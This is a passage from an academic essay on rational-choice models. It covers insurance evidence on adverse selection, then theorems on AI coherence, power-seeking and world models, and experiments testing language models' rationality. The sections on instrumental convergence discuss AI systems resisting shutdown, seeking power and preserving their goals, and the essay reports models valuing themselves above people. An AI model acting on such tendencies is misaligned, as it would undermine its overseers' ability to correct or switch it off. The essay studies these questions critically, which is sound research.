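| **Compulsory cover only** | 3,696 | 302 |
| **Comprehensive cover** | 2,203 | 132 |

Of the drivers with basic cover, 7.6% made a claim, against 5.7% of those with comprehensive cover, the opposite of what adverse selection would produce. But insurers can see a driver's age, job and car and set prices accordingly, so this comparison isn't a fair test. Chiappori and Salanié therefore used such facts to predict how likely each driver was to buy comprehensive cover and how likely to make a claim. They then checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also made more claims than predicted. To their surprise, they found almost no correlation.

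Their statistical model could have missed some patterns, since the information that insurers use can be combined in more than two million ways. Maliar and Salanié reran the test with neural networks, which can find complicated patterns that researchers haven't specified in advance. The networks predicted purchases and claims much better than the original method, but the correlation stayed close to zero, and no group of reasonable size showed clear evidence of a positive one.

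Other studies of car insurance had different results. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues derived the prediction for a wider range of markets and found a positive correlation in a French dataset. In *Asymmetric Information and Learning* (2005), Alma Cohen found one among an Israeli insurer's experienced customers but not among beginners.

Cohen's result suggests that beginners may not yet know how well they drive, just as Akerlof's owners learn about a car only by owning it for a while. If beginners' ignorance explains the zero correlation in the French data, the data don't count against Sugden's inference from imaginary markets to real ones, because the sellers in the model have private knowledge and the French beginners don't. But that explanation needs independent evidence. An economist who infers from the zero correlation alone that drivers have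 no private knowledge has made it impossible for the data to contradict the model.

A positive correlation is ambiguous too. Drivers with comprehensive cover may become careless because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. These drivers would then have more accidents even if, when they bought the cover, they knew nothing about their own risk that the insurer didn't.

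### British annuities

An annuity pays its owner an income until death, so the customers who live longest cost the most. The type of annuity people choose probably doesn't make many of them live much longer, so moral hazard is less of a problem. In *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004), Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba studied the records of a large British company.

They found clear signs of selection in some features of the contracts. People who chose payments that start low and rise over time, which are worth most to someone who expects a long life, lived longer than other customers. People who chose guaranteed payments to their heirs for some years if they died early tended to die sooner. But customers who bought larger annuities did not live noticeably longer than those who bought smaller ones, so a researcher who looked only at the amounts would have found no adverse selection.

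Mäki's account easily accommodates such a mixture. If private knowledge is only one of several causes, another cause can hide its effect, as friction can hold a block still on a slope. But an economist can always imagine a hidden cause after the fact. Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) found evidence of one in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, a study of American insurance for nursing-home care. People with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than people without it. But the researchers also had people's own earlier estimates of how likely they were to need one. Those who expected to need care were more likely both to buy insurance and to enter a home, even after allowing for what insurers knew about them. Cautious people also bought more insurance but were less likely to need care. The two effects cancelled out, so the usual test finds nothing in this market,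 despite good evidence for the cause that Akerlof described.

The same results support Cartwright's caution. How private knowledge affects a market depends on what else differs between customers and which contracts they can choose, so nobody could have predicted the pattern in British annuities from the used-car model alone. Gilboa and colleagues would treat the French drivers and the British annuitants as two more cases to compare with the next market. That is sensible, but it gives an economist little help when the next market resembles both.

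All these studies compare customers who chose for themselves. Jie Bai, in *Melons as Lemons*, instead changed what sellers could prove. Sellers in a Chinese city could tell which watermelons were sweet, but shoppers could not. Bai gave randomly chosen sellers a laser-cut label that was hard to counterfeit. These sellers began to offer sweeter melons and earned more, but the improvement disappeared after the experiment ended. They chose what quality to sell, unlike the owners in Akerlof's main model, who are stuck with the cars they have. But Akerlof also argued more generally that sellers have little reason to offer good products if buyers judge every product by the average, and that brand names can give them a reason. The experiment is direct evidence for that claim, at least for watermelons.

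## Theorems about ideal agents as predictions about AI

Nobody can collect data on AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have often used theorems about ideal agents to predict how more capable systems will behave. They have argued that these systems will maximise expected utility, seek power or contain an accurate model of the world. To apply a theorem to real systems, they need a further premise about those systems, and most of the disputes concern that premise.

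### Three trades that lose three dollars

According to the coherence argument, a capable agent will act as an expected-utility maximiser, because other agents can exploit it if it doesn't. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made it widely known.

The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose a software agent rents a server for its owner. It prefers Dublin to Oslo, Madrid to Dublin and Oslo to Madrid, and it will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with a server in Oslo.

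1. A trader offers Dublin for Oslo plus $1, and the agent accepts.
2. The trader offers Madrid for Dublin plus $1, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers Oslo for Madrid plus $1, and the agent accepts.

The agent is back in Oslo with $3 less, and the trader can start again. Defenders of the argument add the empirical premise that something will stop such losses. The agent may notice them and change its behavior, its developers may correct it, or competitors may drive it out.

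But these trades are a loss only if the agent cares about nothing except where its server is. If it moves its data often to make life harder for hackers, $3 may be a fair price for three moves. This is the same problem as with the dinner guest's slices of cake, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated it generally in 2018. If a theorist may treat each complete history as a separate option, they can fit a utility function to any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches. So the claim that an AI system will maximise some utility function predicts nothing until someone specifies what the function may depend on. Defenders of the claim usually have in mind things like money and servers, which is a reasonable assumption about the system but doesn't follow from any theorem.

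### An agent with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves that an agent must either be describable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit an expected-utility function, but does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can sell anyone with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It establishes that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

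Thornley doubts the completeness assumption. Suppose an agent spending a charity's money can fund either a clinic or a school. It prefers the clinic with $1,000 left over to the same clinic with nothing left over, but it has no preference between the school and either version of the clinic. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because if the agent thought the school exactly as good as the clinic with nothing left over, an extra $1,000 would make it prefer the clinic. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the two versions of the clinic different numbers and give the school the same number as both.

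A trader can try to pump this agent too. Suppose the agent starts with the clinic and the $1,000. The trader offers the school in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the plain clinic for the school, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it $1,000 worse off. But its preferences don't require it to accept either offer. It can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it refuses the plain clinic and keeps the school, because it has already given up the clinic with the money. Thornley shows that the rule protects the agent from every pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson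 has published money-pump arguments for the other axioms, but they assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent.

One reply is that the rule will gradually make the agent look like a maximiser. Suppose it gives up the richer clinic for a school in one town, and a year later gives up a school for the poorer clinic in another. The two trades together lose it $1,000. To prevent this, it has to apply the rule across its whole history and refuse trades that its preferences alone would have allowed. An observer who saw only the trades might conclude that it had complete preferences.

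In another reply, from 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that makes a change only if every member approves. Suppose one member cares about health and the other about education, and tomorrow the agent will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One offer adds 3 to health and takes 1 from education, and the other adds 3 to education and takes 1 from health. The committee would block either offer tomorrow because one member would lose. But if the members agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each gains 1 on average (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1). An agent that keeps to this agreement acts as if it maximised the sum of the two values.

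Both replies seem right about agents that plan ahead thoroughly, and they weaken Thornley's case as a forecast. But they don't supply the missing theorem, because the charity's agent can follow the better plan and still have no preference about anything the plan doesn't cover. That matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build useful agents that don't mind when people shut them down. Experiments would have to show whether training could produce such an agent, and whether further training would then fill in its preferences.

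Selection pressure gives only limited support to the prediction that AI systems will be coherent. Friedman trusted his model of the billiard player because bad players don't remain experts. A money pump likewise removes only agents that someone exploits. Developers select systems for how well they do particular tasks, so an inconsistency that doesn't hurt performance on those tasks can survive. Some defenders of the coherence argument accept that even a very powerful system could be inconsistent about something that never comes up.

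The way language models are trained may even prevent them from having consistent preferences. They learn to predict the next word of a text, so when asked to choose, they give an answer that is likely to follow the question. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this guarantees intransitive preferences. Suppose a model considers three rankings of the servers equally likely: Dublin, Oslo, Madrid; Oslo, Madrid, Dublin; and Madrid, Dublin, Oslo. Dublin beats Oslo in two of the three, Oslo beats Madrid in two, and Madrid beats Dublin in two. If the model always gives the likelier answer and gets each question in a separate prompt, it will have the same circular preferences as the agent that lost $3.

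Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. His result depends on assumptions about the model's probabilities, including that they leave some uncertainty about which option is better. He accepts that a model may avoid trading in a circle within a single conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers. A trader might therefore have to spread the trades across separate conversations.

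### Why most rewards favour staying on

An agent that maximises expected utility could be harmless, depending on what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this is less reassuring than it seems, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of this claim, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

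Suppose a robot in a hallway can switch itself off for good, or go through a door and then settle permanently in either the kitchen or the lab. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the three final situations carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | Kitchen | Lab | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
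| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. The proof relies on symmetry. Whenever switching off is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's gives a case in which staying on is best, so switching off can't be best in more than half the cases. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds for any reward function in any environment with the right symmetries. Suppose the final situations that one choice can lead to include a copy of the set that a second choice can lead to. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

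They also define the power of a state *s* as the average success an agent could have from there across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V* is the highest discounted total of rewards the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the state through the door has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

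An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In a counterexample from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen if the more powerful state is a detour on the way to most of the states worth reaching.

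Predicting from the theorem that a real system will resist shutdown requires assuming that the system acts nearly optimally and that its goal resembles a typical rearrangement of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards rather than picking a rearrangement at random. They also don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others. They still expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies.

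The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the robot could choose whether a red, green or blue light shows when it is off, and the modeller counted these as three final situations, switching off would be best for three-fifths of the rearrangements. The theorem allows this description, although it seems silly, so the modeller must already have a view about which differences a goal is likely to depend on.

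Alexander Turner, the lead author, has warned against reading too much into this work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he withdrew some of his early wording because one of the links he had shown between power and convergence was "a bit tautological". In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that developers use reward to reinforce the behaviour that earned it, which need not produce a system that seeks reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning may simply acquire cleaning habits. If so, a theorem about policies that maximise reward doesn't directly describe what training produces.

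In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered any decision procedure with an adjustable setting. One example picks option A if the setting is 1 and option B if it is any number from 2 to 6. It optimises nothing, yet it picks B for five of the six settings. They call a procedure retargetable if changing the setting can switch its choice in this way. A "stubborn" procedure that picks A whatever the setting isn't retargetable. They show that, for most settings, retargetable procedures end up in the larger set of outcomes.

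This is an improvement, because trained systems are far from optimal but developers can train them to do many different things. However, the result still only counts settings and doesn't predict which ones developers will use. A company that wants a robot to switch off on request will look for one of the minority of settings that produce this, and it may also try to make that behavior hard to change. The theorem gives a reason to think that robots won't switch off on request by accident, but it doesn't show how hard it is to train them to do so.

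### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open, but finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concludes that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

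Such a tendency can be slight. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each of the certain outcomes, because averaging two values makes a very high result rarer. Knowing only that the agent is rational would hardly help predict its choice.

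David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. The weaker claim that power is useful for most goals does not imply that power is worth what it takes to get it. A robot that wants a clean kitchen would benefit from owning the building, but trying to seize the building might be a poor way to get the kitchen clean. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may want power without wanting to destroy every rival.

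These criticisms seem right about what anyone has proved, but they don't show that advanced systems will be safe. A system powerful enough to seize control with little effort or risk might do so even if it had only a weak reason to. Whether a system could seize control that easily depends on its abilities and on the precautions people take, which the theorems don't cover.

Other philosophers dispute one item on the list, goal preservation. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If a cleaning robot lets someone rewrite it to care about painting, it no longer has a cleaning goal to fail at. One could answer that when the robot agrees to the rewrite, it still has its cleaning goal and predicts that the kitchen will be dirtier. For forecasting, though, whether the robot would resist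 matters more than whether agreeing would be irrational. Whether it resists depends on how far ahead it looks when it picks an action.

### What a doctor's decisions reveal

Some theorems assume that a system is competent, which outsiders can check, and show what it must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, without further training. Its example is a doctor who moves to a new ward where the patients have already had some treatment.

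A simple version shows how the proof works. Suppose 80% of patients on a mouldy ward have an infection, and removing the mould would reduce this to 60%. A doctor can't tell who is infected and must treat everyone or no one. She gains 1 for each infected patient she treats and loses 1 for each healthy one, so she should treat if more than half are infected. Suppose she then learns that a randomly chosen share *q* of the patients have already been cured. On the mouldy ward, the infected share becomes 0.8(1 − *q*), so she should stop treating when *q* passes 3/8. If the mould has been removed, the share is 0.6(1 − *q*), so she should stop when *q* passes 1/6.

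An observer who doesn't know the infection rates can calculate them from the points where a competent doctor switches, since 0.5/(1 − 3/8) = 0.8 and 0.5/(1 − 1/6) = 0.6. The observer can also tell from the difference between them that mould affects infection. If mouldy wards had more infections only because their patients were older and sicker, cleaning a ward would not change its infection rate, and the right switching point would stay at 3/8. A doctor who knew only that mould and infection were correlated would switch at the wrong point in one of these two cases.

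Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best choices under all such changes and their random mixtures determine a complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. If the choices are slightly worse than the best, they determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the utility lost. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after a change.

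Consistency alone could never support such a conclusion. A doctor who never treats anyone is consistent, and a theorist can describe her as maximising expected utility by assuming she believes nobody is infected, whether or not any of her patients are. A competent doctor's choices must suit her actual patients and change in the right way when someone intervenes on the ward. A doctor with a false causal model might do well on one ward but would fail after some interventions, just as the baker's books forecast sales well until the council fixed the price.

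The premise is very demanding because the doctor must decide well after changes to every variable in the environment, including ones she can't observe, though she may be told what has changed. The proof also assumes that her decision doesn't affect anything else that determines her utility. The proof therefore covers diagnosis better than treatment, and excludes a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, and that agents that can handle fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but less.

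### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, leave the environment unchanged and vary the goal. Their agent receives instructions made up of a sequence of up to *n* steps, and must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of moving from any state to any other after any action, with an error of at most

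√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, the agent can handle 101 steps and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time. The robot's goal is to push ten times and open the door either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A capable robot will commit to "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 6 and to "at most *k*" from 7 upward. From the point where it switches, we can estimate the success rate at roughly two in three, and a longer series of pushes would make the estimate more precise.

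By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. Representation theorems typically concern such choices, which is another reason they reveal so little about what an agent has learned.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment.

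Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, allows it to act partly at random, and covers environments it can't fully observe. Suppose a robot sees a closed door that someone may have locked an hour ago. If the right bet on whether the door will open depends on whether the robot saw the key turn, a robot that bets well must keep some record of that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result in a similar direction. But Nayebi stresses that good performance implies only the knowledge that the tasks test. Even perfect performance on his tests doesn't generally show what an agent could say about counterfactuals, such as whether pulling the door would have worked when pushing it failed.

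All these results assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, apart from known interventions in the 2024 theorem. That assumption is reasonable for a door but not for an inspector who learns from the robot's past behaviour. A system's goal also can't be read off its world model. Richens and colleagues use an agent's choices and goal to recover its model, whereas inverse reinforcement learning needs a model to recover the goal from the choices. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model therefore can't use one method to get the input for the other.

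The word "contain" is also easy to misread. In the 2025 theorem, it means that a capable agent's choices already encode the information in a world model, not that the agent consults one. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem just as well. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents and describes world modelling as a missing piece in current research on them, but the theorem doesn't show that engineers should build one in.

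To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to intervene inside it, as Ballesta and colleagues did with their monkeys. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training data.

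## Tests of rational-agent models on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for the tests in earlier sections. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next, and can change the wording one word at a time. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the researcher can also read and alter the model's internal activity. Most experiments so far have changed only the prompt. These experiments can show whether a model's choices are consistent and how instructions affect them, but they reveal much less about what produces the choices.

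### Consistent shopping

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, reported the first well-known result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in four kinds of decision, about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. This is weak evidence of how GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, made its choices, since a shopper who splits her money by habit would also score high.

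Andrews also lists later, less favorable results. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made it violate GARP substantially more. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though models did better when they generated more reasoning before answering.

Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, since it isn't obvious that a model playing an economist should agree with the same model playing a forecaster. That seems right for testing whether there is a coherent agent. But a company whose software changes the role from one customer to the next would still want to know how much the model's choices change with the role.

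He also proposes richer tests. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 60% probability to no rain. A trader could sell it one ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The model would pay 30 cents for each ticket, based on its probabilities, and collect 50 cents whatever the weather, so it would lose 10 cents on tickets with a total face value of a dollar. For any set of related events, a computer can find the bets with the largest guaranteed loss. That loss is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

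Another test covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When both cost $1, it buys 5 of each. Later, with more to spend, it buys 7 rain tickets at $2 and 4 dry ones at $1. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost $11 on the first occasion, when the model had only $10. But no risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would make them. Buying equal amounts at equal prices suggests that the model considers rain and dry weather equally likely. To justify the second purchase, it would then have to value an extra dollar twice as much in rain as in dry weather, even though it will have more money if it rains. Echenique and Saito published the general form of this test in 2015, but Andrews, writing in August 2026, knew of nobody who had run it on a language model.

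Andrews also suggests using such tests in training, by penalising a model for inconsistent answers. This would need no human judgements about which answers are good. Some encouraging evidence comes from a related method. Aguiar and Kashaev took a model built to forecast time series, trained it further on invented choices that satisfy GARP, and found that it predicted real consumers' choices much better. But Andrews reports no experiments with his own penalties, and he stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims.

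A model might also learn to pass the test without becoming more sensible, as the economists in Harbaugh's experiment did by choosing bundles at the ends of the budget lines. Its developers would need to combine the penalty with a signal about which choices are good, as Andrews recommends.

### Attitudes to risk

Before a language model produces a word or part of a word, it gives every candidate a score, known as a logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the language model then picks a candidate exactly as in economists' logit model of choice, with scores in place of utilities. Economists have to estimate people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open-weight language model's scores directly.

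Evidence that models have preferences has to come from comparing scores across questions. The equivalence is not such evidence, because it also holds when a model is completing a recipe. Scores within a single question can't be intransitive, because they are numbers and any ranking by number is transitive.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. All 12 passed the tests about content. They always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. They did much worse when something irrelevant changed:

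| | No cycles | Same portfolio under both letters | Worse third option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 (8B)** | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| **Gemma 4 (31B)** | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| **Claude 4.6 Sonnet** | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

A perfect score is 1 in every column. In the middle column, a score near 0 means that a model almost always picked the same letter even though both letters stood for the same portfolio. In the last column, a score of 0.5 means that the odds of choosing one portfolio over another changed threefold when the researchers added a third that was worse than both. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the Llama model is small and old, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the same failures.

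Llama's high score in the last column may partly reflect how weakly it responds to anything, including a third option. An extra percentage point of expected return moved the logarithm of its odds by only about 0.04, compared with about 1.5 for Gemma 4. When Buchanan and Foster later trained copies of Llama to respond more strongly to differences in value, their scores on this test fell as that response grew.

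They rightly argue that a bias towards one letter does no harm when the two portfolios are identical. But they also averaged each comparison over both orders before looking for cycles. A user who asks only once doesn't get that correction and might see more cycles when the options are close.

To measure attitudes to risk, they fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. It was positive for every model but varied almost fourfold. For GPT-4o it was about 0.007, and for the smaller GPT-4o mini about 0.004. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. According to the fitted functions, GPT-4o would choose the riskier one about a third of the time and GPT-4o mini about two-thirds of the time. An investor who left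 the choice to one of these models would be getting that model's attitude to risk, probably without knowing it.

These are good estimates of what the models do in a narrow task. Buchanan and Foster caution that a model might choose differently if it reasoned first or faced another kind of decision.

### Preferences about everything

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a much broader set of preferences. They showed models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse, and asked which was better. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean m and a variance v, and chose the numbers that best fitted the formula

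P(x over y) = Φ((mₓ − mᵧ) / √(vₓ + vᵧ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

They found that larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, fitted the formula better, and came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of these values were alarming, and in certain comparisons models appeared to value themselves above people.

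Forcing a choice can make preferences look more definite than they are. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look exactly indifferent. It might instead have no preference, like the charity's agent in the last section. Only a slight improvement to one option would show the difference.

The formula also gives every outcome its own utility. A model that prefers a gift of $1,000 to a horse should also prefer $2,000 to the horse, but the formula would fit a model that didn't. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models by systematically varying outcomes in this way. Andrews reports that such stress tests found substantial incoherence, and he considers the strength of the original finding contested, which seems fair. The cycles may well become rarer in larger models, but a utility function that fits a list of outcomes is a poor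 basis for forecasts about outcomes that aren't on it.

### The probabilities behind a diagnosis

The probability a language model states may not be the one that guides its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to check this without assuming anything about how the model weighs one kind of mistake against another.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses contain information missing from the 40% estimate. Someone who diagnosed the patients using only that estimate couldn't have sorted them so well.

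The researchers ran this test on GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, using four medical problems. The stated probabilities failed in all 16 combinations of model configuration and problem. However, knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by only about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The decisions also usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The one clear exception was Llama-4 Scout's diagnoses of fever patients.

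The test requires that the value of a decision depend on nothing about the patient except whether they are ill. Otherwise a theorist could describe any pattern of diagnoses as rational, as with the dinner guest's slices of cake.

A model can fail this test without concealing what it has worked out. If it reports its belief slightly inaccurately, or reaches a slightly different belief each time it reasons, its decisions will also contain information missing from its report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for this by treating the belief as a hidden number that no single answer reveals exactly.

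They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision. They assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1 determined how likely each answer was, and that the odds of acting always rose with *z*. They then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

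For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. For weaker models, both the predictions and the stated probabilities were much worse.

Some questions specified the stakes in three equivalent ways. For example, the researchers might tell a model to act if the probability was above one in three, offer it a bet that won 2 points or lost 1, or tell it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. An expected-utility maximiser who cared only about points would act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two newest models in the study, mostly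 did not show such effects.

In the most demanding check, the researchers fitted the model of behaviour to decisions in two areas under two descriptions of the stakes, then used it to predict decisions in the third area under the third description. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest language models. A theory of beliefs should transfer to new cases in this way, and a table of past answers couldn't. Because the researchers changed the stakes themselves, the result is also evidence about how these language models respond to that intervention.

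It is weaker evidence that a belief inside the model causes both the probabilities and the decisions. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs helps predict behaviour, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The later study also found that a belief can belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. DeepSeek V3.2 and a smaller Gemma model each reasoned about a case several times and gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The earlier study asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, so it may often have compared two different beliefs.

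### Telling a model which mistakes matter

Researchers can use a model's probabilities to estimate what costs would explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same models and medical problems in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They estimated the costs of missing an illness and of deferring the decision, each relative to the cost of a false alarm.

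Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill, and behaves as though a missed illness has a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out 1.2, so the model should defer. If a hospital tells it to treat a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm, the expected loss of ruling the illness out falls to 0.3, and the model should rule it out. This prediction assumes that the instruction changes the losses but not the probability.

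Yamin and colleagues compared such predictions with what happened when they gave the models new costs or better probabilities. They report that the fitted costs were useful for predicting how much a change in a model's priorities would help, even though the models weren't fully consistent. But all the models had trouble adopting the costs they were given and describing the costs that explained their own decisions. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a model's account of its priorities, or assume that the model has followed an instruction to change them.

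GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions much more closely in Smolin and Wilder's study. It is a newer model, but it also had simpler decisions to make, without the option to defer, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem has gone away. The fitted costs also depend on the stated probabilities, so even slight errors in the probabilities carry over into the costs.

### Beliefs about other players

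Some early experiments on games found a similar gap between predicting and acting. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players prefer different meeting places but would rather meet than not. Human players often take turns, but GPT-4 failed to do so when the other player alternated between the two places. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A rational player wouldn't need to be asked, since her choice already depends on what she expects.

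Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the gap inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B), all much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. The models played a version of poker, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word, and simple two-action games against opponents with a fixed strategy.

While a model was about to choose its action, the researchers recorded its internal activity. They then trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to work out from this activity what the model couldn't see, such as an opponent's card. They also asked the model directly. In four of the five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. (In the fifth, guessing the secret word, they had to use a cruder method of reading the activity.)

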